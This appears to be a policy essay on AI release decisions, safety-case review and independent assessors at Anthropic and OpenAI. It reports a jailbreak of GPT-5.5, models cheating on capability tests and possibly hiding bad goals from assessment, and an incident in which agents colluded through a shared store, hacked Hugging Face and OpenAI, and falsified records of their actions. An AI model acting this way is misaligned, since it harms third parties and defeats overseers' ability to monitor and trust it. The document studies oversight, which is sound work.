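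Changes to thresholds also need a separate decision-maker. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, which follows the same procedure as a release. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore approve changes to the limits on their own decisions unless the board intervenes.

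As METR notes, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the EU code requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. These rules make it harder for a developer to ignore a threshold but still let the developer revise it.

Some revisions make a framework stricter. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in 2026 Google added levels below its critical thresholds and a higher standard of security for three kinds of dangerous capability. To allow useful changes while discouraging self-serving ones, a developer could apply each new threshold only to models it has not yet started testing. If it needs to apply one sooner, it could publish the result under both the old and new versions. If the results agree, readers don't need to guess why the developer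 made the change.

### Governments as assessors and deciders

A government could set limits that a developer cannot rewrite, but much of governments' involvement before releases has been to assess models. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how this worked for a model OpenAI released in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute spent six hours attacking the model's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a method that would give users access to the model's dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI said it fixed the problem and that, in its own tests, the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak, but the institute could not verify this.

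The institute's work was still useful, because it led OpenAI to change the safeguards. But OpenAI itself then judged whether the changes were good enough and released the model. Transformer accepted that the safeguards might be sound. It objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, and that a developer has no obligation to act on what government testers find. A second test of the final version would have reduced the first problem, although failing to find a jailbreak in another six hours would prove less than finding one.

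The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assesses models before release if developers allow it. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

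The withdrawal shows that a government can act quickly and that a developer cannot always have the final say, but it does not show that the government's decisions follow from its assessments. The Commerce Department has both the testers and the power to impose export controls, so assessment and decision are separate only within one department. A government can also have motives unrelated to safety. In April, Anthropic was in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. That does not mean the dispute influenced the withdrawal, but published criteria and test results would help outsiders judge whether it did. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

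### Employees who doubt their strongest models

Some of the people best placed to assess an unreleased model have no formal part in deciding whether to release it. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

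OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

The report is a serious warning, but it does not establish how common these doubts are. "Many" employees could still be a small share of either company, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to journalists. Before deciding whether to release a model, each company could find out by giving an anonymous survey to staff who have worked with it. If the results went straight to the board, executives could not soften them first.

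Anthropic's point about internal use applies to all the procedures in the table. A developer that keeps a model inside the company avoids a decision about public release, but its employees may still give the model access to important systems and use it to build the next one. Anthropic's policy gives the company up to 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier models. By then, the model may have been in use for weeks. Developers therefore need a separate assessor and a recorded decision before internal use begins and again before release.

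## Writing and reviewing a safety case

A safety case records why a developer thinks a model is safe enough to use or release. The developer's own staff usually write it, and whoever reviews it has to judge a system that the author knows much better.

### Why developers write their own cases

The people who trained a model know what data they used, which tests they abandoned, where the model runs inside the company and which strange results nobody has explained. An outsider would need months to learn this, mostly from the same people. Writing the safety case is also supposed to teach the developer something. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators write a safety case for each North Sea installation and submit it to a regulator. He saw the case mainly as a way for a company to assure itself that its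 operations were safe. A company that hires someone else to write its case may learn little from it.

The drawback of a safety case is that its authors start with the conclusion and look for support. Suppose a developer's staff know 20 facts that bear on a model's safety, of which 14 are reassuring and six are worrying. A case built on the 14 would contain no false statements, so a reviewer who checked every sentence would approve it. To notice the omission, the reviewer would have to find out about the other six, which only the developer knows. The authors may not realise they have left anything out, because they may have had a plausible reason for thinking each of the six irrelevant.

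Having the reviewer write the case would not solve this, because the reviewer would then have an argument to defend and somebody else would have to review it.

### How three parties approved the Nimrod

An independent adviser and a careful customer should be able to catch what an author leaves out. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft had an independent adviser and a customer with the power to reject it. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave for the government, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified this danger and prevented the accident.

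BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, did most of the work on the case between 2001 and 2004. Haddon-Cave found that BAE planned the work badly and rushed it. The company left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, often with only a vague note that they needed further work. When BAE handed over the case in 2004, its representatives gave the impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

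The independent adviser was QinetiQ, a defence technology company. It never established what its role was, and it sent a poorly briefed representative to the main handover meeting. It then approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

The customer, a project team in the Ministry of Defence, put a fairly junior person in charge of the case with too little supervision and accepted BAE's reports without reading them carefully. The team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and classed the fire risk from the hot pipe as tolerable.

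Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it became a paperwork exercise because people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway after about 30 years of flying.

If three parties examine a case independently and each misses one hazard in five, fewer than one hazard in 100 will get past all three. The Nimrod's crews did not get this protection, because the adviser did not read the reports and the customer barely checked them. Each party could also take comfort from the others' involvement. An organisation chart would still have shown three separate roles, so anyone judging such a split should ask each party what it read and what it changed as a result.

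Haddon-Cave wanted organisations to write safety cases in-house, keep them short and easy to understand, and call them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of assembling proof of safety.

### Five reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's risk reports come fairly close to this, because its own staff write them and estimate how much risk remains. METR has reviewed these reports repeatedly since 2025 and published its criticisms, so outsiders can see what happens when a reviewer does read the case. The table shows what access METR had, how long it took, and what control Anthropic had over what METR published.

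| Review | Evidence beyond the public report | Time | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, written answers, calls with staff | 69 days | Checked for confidential information and changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | 21 days until METR finished | Could veto or redact, and METR reworded one minor point |
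| May 2026 | Internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results | 52 days until METR finished | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Published 67 days after the public report | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| November 2026 | Internal version of the report, extensive company data, about 15 interviews | 85 days | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence from a companion assessment |

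### A checklist that exposed a mistake

The series began with a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage work in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described the report as practice for requirements that its safety policy might later impose. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by METR and one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments.

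In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic relied too heavily on the model's written reasoning. A model might learn to act on a bad goal without writing about it, and then neither the monitors nor the tests would show much.

METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that its judgment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm each one. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Anthropic replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic knew the system far better than METR did, but it had been wrong about this until METR asked for its evidence.

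An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor. METR added some issues between the two versions and Anthropic settled others with explanations, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much Anthropic fixed.

METR received the internal review shortly after it began work. The review gave METR the opinion of people who knew the system, but it might also have steered METR towards the same concerns. A reviewer could avoid this by writing down its own main objections before reading the internal review.

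METR (2025) acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and that its methods "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". The checklist worked because Anthropic looked again and reported what it found. BAE might not have done the same, since Haddon-Cave found that it had withheld the number of open hazards.

### What a revision can fix

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave METR a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March.

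METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but made two major objections. First, Anthropic had tested the model's behaviour mostly in artificial scenarios, which the model might recognise as tests. METR had also seen misbehaviour that these tests had not caught. While measuring the models' abilities, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although the test conditions differed. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide bad goals from the company's assessment. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities beyond a survey of 16 employees.

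After the revision, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One of these was that Anthropic's argument considered only goals that a model might develop during reinforcement learning, although earlier stages of training could also produce bad goals. Six days was long enough to repair the argument, but both major objections remained because meeting them would have required new experiments.

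METR published reviews of both versions and recommended the review of the original, where readers can see what Anthropic got wrong when it worked without help. If METR had published only its review of the final version, the case would have looked stronger than the one Anthropic originally wrote.

Anthropic's private answers could also weaken its case. The company told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had flaws and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments had unnoticed flaws.

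METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that the company had enough evidence in February. The evidence is also fairly weak. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 30% chance of causing a visible incident in its first few weeks. If no incident occurs, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 3.6%. It falls even less if a dangerous model would hide what it is doing, because a visible incident would then be less likely. The people responsible for the Nimrod similarly inferred from 30 years of flying that the aircraft was safe, although METR also read the safety case.

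### A true conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR next examined another part of Anthropic's February risk report, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The company reasoned that the model could not yet replace one of its entry-level researchers, and relied mainly on the same survey of 16 employees.

Three of the 16 had at first said that Opus 4.6 would probably be able to replace such a researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools, and two had said it already could. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) considered it a significant error that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

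METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes other problems with the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so somebody who saw a 40% chance and somebody who saw almost none would have given the same answer. Employees also read in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

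Following up only the worrying answers could also have biased the result. Suppose each of the 16 employees had a one in five chance of misreading the question. The follow-up would then correct about one mistake among the five worrying answers, but about two mistakes among the 11 reassuring answers would go unnoticed. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Even so, Anthropic should have either contacted all 16 or left the original answers alone.

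METR also made the broader objection that a case ruling out only full automation of research would miss a danger. AI could greatly speed up research without fully replacing researchers, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, but still agreed with it. By then, METR had results from its own tests, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report.

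This distinction matters to a decider. Opus 4.6 was probably safe in this respect, but Anthropic could not safely have used the same argument for its next model, which would have no public record at the time of the decision. METR finished its review on 27 April, when Anthropic already had the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk assessment nor the review covered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey count in a revised report. It again published reviews of both versions and recommended the original.

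### A veto that nobody used

ai.rud.is dates Anthropic's next risk report to 14 August 2026. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) even included a review of that estimate by Claude. Such a review may catch errors, but it isn't independent of the models under assessment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

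A veto can influence a reviewer even if it is never used, because the reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid a veto. Readers also can't normally tell how many reviews a developer has blocked. In the spring, Anthropic had partly dealt with this by allowing METR to say publicly, throughout each review, that the review was under way. If METR had then published nothing, people could have asked why.

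### Public and private accounts of a twofold speed-up

The most serious disagreement was over the same report's section on automated research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated this, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) on the day the report came out.

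Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR's figure of 1.97 for the acceleration came from one of the leading indicators in this version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

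The public version put the company below 2, which was accurate because the figure was 1.97. But Anthropic's early warning threshold was a doubling, and only readers of the private version learned that the company might be above it. A reviewer who had only the public report would have found no error to correct.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold above which Anthropic's policy calls for closer monitoring and more systematic tests. When the review appeared, the models were 113 days old, nearly twice the average gap between releases at the leading companies. If they had already crossed the threshold, the extra monitoring and tests should have started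 months earlier.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published the review together with a much larger study of its own, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, instead of only checking what the company had written about the speedup.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data, but no payment. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased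 models itself.

For its main measurement, METR used a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. It compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
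| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the third row is wider because it also reflects uncertainty about which models to include and how hard the test questions are. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

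METR combined this measurement with other evidence, much of it confidential. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR gave the polls little weight, as it had the survey of 16 employees, although the survey had suggested low risk and the polls suggested higher risk. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the model to train.

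METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. A company could therefore truthfully deny that AI had doubled the speed of its research, even though its models were improving twice as fast as before. Because Anthropic's threshold concerns the overall pace, the total acceleration seems more relevant than AI's share of it.

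Not all of METR's staff interpreted the evidence the same way. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). She was writing in November about the new assessment, whereas METR's review covered the models of 15 July, so the dates may explain some of the difference.

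### Evidence that readers cannot check

METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

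According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so someone who helps decide on its releases was defending limits on what outsiders could learn about the evidence.

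Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. A detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help competitors, and people who worry about the pace of AI development have grounds to keep it private. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so readers can't tell from this reason alone whether the company removed more than it needed to. Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion less favourable than its own, which is some evidence that it was not using redactions to hide bad news.

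The redactions mattered more because the evidence was unclear. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right. Another expert could have read the same material and reached a different conclusion. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge how long the acceleration could last. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the assessment at all.

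In its earlier reviews, METR found Anthropic's redactions small and mostly justified, and the hidden material did not greatly affect its conclusions. By November it had seen far more of the company's evidence, and the public could check less of METR's reasoning. Deeper access makes a reviewer's opinion better informed, but outsiders then have to take more of it on trust. A second reviewer with the same access could reduce this problem without publishing any secrets.

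### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can adapt METR's methods to almost any safety case.

1. **Restate the claim.** METR broke each report into separate claims. For each one, it judged whether Anthropic had presented enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. Because it kept these judgments apart, it could accept a conclusion in May while rejecting the argument for it. The restated claim should also name the models and uses it covers, so that nobody applies it to a newer model by default.

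2. **List the evidence that would refute the claim.** The reviewer should do this before reading the author's evidence. METR's checklist asked whether the model had ever deliberately done badly on a test, and whether staff knew anything else that would change an outsider's view of its abilities. It then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, who gave broadly consistent answers. If one employee in five would know that an answer was wrong, one interview has a 20% chance of exposing the error and ten have an 89% chance.

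3. **Check what the author has withheld.** METR asked how much Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing material affected any disagreement. The reviewer should also compare the wording of the public and private versions, especially near a threshold. A phrase such as "less than two" can be true in both and still give different impressions.

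4. **Record each disagreement and how it ended.** METR graded its objections by whether they could change the conclusion. It also marked issues that Anthropic had resolved with private information, since readers would otherwise not know why METR had dropped them. The reviewer should keep the first version of the review, because a decider needs to know how much the author missed as well as what remains wrong.

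5. **State whether the decision is still open.** In all five reviews, Anthropic was already using the models when METR published its findings. METR could still influence the precautions around those models, the wording of the reports and the tests for later models, but not the original decision to use them. A reviewer who finishes too late for one decision should name the next decision that the finding ought to affect. In November this was easy to identify, because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published.

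## Setting terms for outside assessors

METR could study Anthropic's research for 11 weeks because the company had agreed to give it access. Such an agreement determines what an outside assessor can find, who else learns of the findings, and whether the developer has to respond to them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded assessments, in which outsiders would get employee-like access, and both companies have now announced terms for them.

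On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of what OpenAI agreed with them.

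| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and how it manages them | Internal tools and systems, nearly the same as for Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
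| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Its own findings, subject to redactions and possible delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts | A report, with no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
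| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal activity | Findings as the work proceeds, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

### Choosing the assessor

Both developers chose their own assessors. This lets the work start without a new law, and a developer is more willing to open its systems to people it trusts. Few organisations have the necessary skills anyway. Anthropic looks for assessors who know how tests of advanced models can go wrong and who own no shares in the company they assess.

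A developer that chooses its own assessor can learn which ones are lenient. Suppose ten organisations are qualified, and eight of them would object to a particular safeguard. A random draw would produce an objection 80% of the time, but a developer that has read their past reports could pick one of the other two. Random assignment was part of a reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. It is less suitable when few organisations can do the work, because the draw may pick one without the right specialists. A committee of the developer's board could instead choose among several candidates that have passed a security check.

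OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who works on site. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Security is a reasonable concern, since METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a developer could also use the power to approve staff to keep out a known critic, so assessors should publish how many people the developer refused and why.

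### Paying the assessor

A developer can pay the assessor a fee. The company that creates the risk then bears the cost, and assessors earn enough to hire more staff, but an assessor that depends on the fee has a reason to please the developer. Donors can pay instead, as they do for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A donor-funded assessor doesn't depend on developers' fees, but its budget depends on what donors want to support. Kalkar and colleagues discuss a third option, a common fund that collects the money and distributes it to qualified evaluators. This option is the most similar to the central fund in Gujarat, but it needs somebody with the authority to make developers contribute.

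Transluce, like METR, accepts computing power from OpenAI but no payment. OpenAI is also providing Transluce with devices and a workspace. Without free use of the models, a small nonprofit could not analyse the huge volume of records that AI agents produce. METR used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits in a single investigation. A developer that can grant or withdraw this much support could use it to reward a friendly assessor, and would have less room to do so if an agreement fixed the allowance before the work started.

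OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Goodfire may help OpenAI build safer models, but decision-makers should give its findings less weight as an independent opinion.

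### Deciding what the assessor can see

An assessor with a narrow question can finish quickly and learns few secrets it could leak. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems.

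The case for broad access is that assessors can't ask about problems they don't know exist. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also pointed out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for instance on whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs.

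Anthropic's terms come closer to this standard. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" too, but Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

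Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, a larger team than METR had for its study of Anthropic. But Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has pre-approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee could therefore hardly raise a concern with Apollo without OpenAI finding out.

Suppose two engineers in a team of 40 know about a flaw. If OpenAI approved ten of the 40 at random, there would be a 44% chance of including at least one of the two, and that person would still have to mention the flaw. Managers who know about the flaw could also leave both engineers off the list. Apollo can ask for more names, but that helps only if it has some idea whom to ask for.

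Charnock and colleagues propose giving assessors the same access as employees who do similar work. The developer would also have to grant any further request unless it gave the assessor a specific reason for refusing. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will know where access was limited even though the refusals stand.

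### Controlling what the assessor publishes

Charnock and colleagues list four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. Secrecy makes it easier for a developer to share bad news, especially about a weakness that attackers could exploit. If people at least know that a review took place, they can ask for the results. A summary can inform a board or the public without revealing technical secrets, but only a detailed report lets other experts check the reasoning. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months.

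The developer's control over the text matters as much as its length. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it. In exchange, they let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. Companies might have shared much less if METR could have published this information without their approval.

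Anthropic gave up its veto for METR's embedded team in October. It can still require redactions, but METR can say when this happens and whether the missing evidence was important to a finding. The heavy redactions in METR's November assessment show how much a developer can hold back without a veto. Apollo has a similar right to explain the effect of redactions under its terms with OpenAI, and OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

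OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Asking the company to confirm a claim is sensible because an employee may be mistaken, but a company can decline to confirm a true claim that is embarrassing. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, though perhaps not what the employee told it.

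Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement bars it from publishing results about such models. The same restriction would have kept the most important part of the Hugging Face incident out of a published assessment, because OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the model mainly responsible was an internal-only prototype it did not intend to release. OpenAI let METR publish findings about that model in August, so its November terms for Transluce are stricter on this point. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, which can act on them, but without the unpublished results the public won't know whether it should have.

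### Escalating a finding and getting an answer

An assessor that finds something serious may need to reach somebody above its usual contact. Charnock and colleagues compare four options. With no formal procedure, the assessor can raise the problem with whoever can fix it fastest, but nobody has to listen. A senior employee responsible for safety knows the systems and can order a repair the same day, but may also have approved the model. In that case, a board committee or another oversight body is more independent, though slower and less expert. Only a government agency might be able to compel the company to act, but the company may share less if every finding could reach a regulator.

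They recommend starting with the senior employee and taking serious or unresolved problems to the board or an equivalent body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, assessors would take the worst cases to a government agency if everything else had failed.

Transluce can raise disagreements with its contact at OpenAI, then with executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or go to the committee directly. This procedure covers disputes about access, redactions and other conditions. The committee receives the full report even without such a dispute, but the published terms don't require the committee to do anything if OpenAI ignores a dangerous result.

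Charnock and colleagues would also require the company to respond to the assessor's recommendations. A senior employee would be formally accountable for reviewing each one. The company would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan, and report its progress periodically. The assessor's own reports would list those the company had not yet addressed. Like the NTSB's recommendations on air safety, the assessor's would not be binding. But if the company refused one, people would know who was responsible and the reason given, which they could check against what happened later.

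### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows what an outside team can learn on terms like these. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and eventually attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, who published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

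They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through a shared software store. The agents left over 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained some small falsification. An assessor relying on OpenAI's summary of those transcripts would have had little chance of discovering this.

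The three investigators spent six days on site, though OpenAI had planned for two. It invited them back a week later to clear up questions about how it had assembled the data, and again in mid-August to provide a fuller set of transcripts. The later visits corrected some misunderstandings. For example, the team thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project until the third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name. A fixed two-day visit would have produced a weaker report, and the team got more time only because OpenAI chose to offer it.

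Even six days was very short for about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. If the three investigators had divided them up and read for eight hours on each day at OpenAI, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

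OpenAI also set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's handling of its investigation, or its planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company's 37-page report covered events before and after the attack. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

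Because of these limits, anyone deciding whether OpenAI should resume similar work would have good independent evidence about how the agents behaved, but only OpenAI's word on why its safeguards had failed and whether the repairs would work. Those two questions are more relevant to the decision. OpenAI says that the outside assessment informed its own analysis, but nothing obliged the company to act on the findings.

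OpenAI's redactions harmed the assessment less than its limits on scope did. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their judgments about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their main findings.

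### The dispute over METR's independence

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators such as METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

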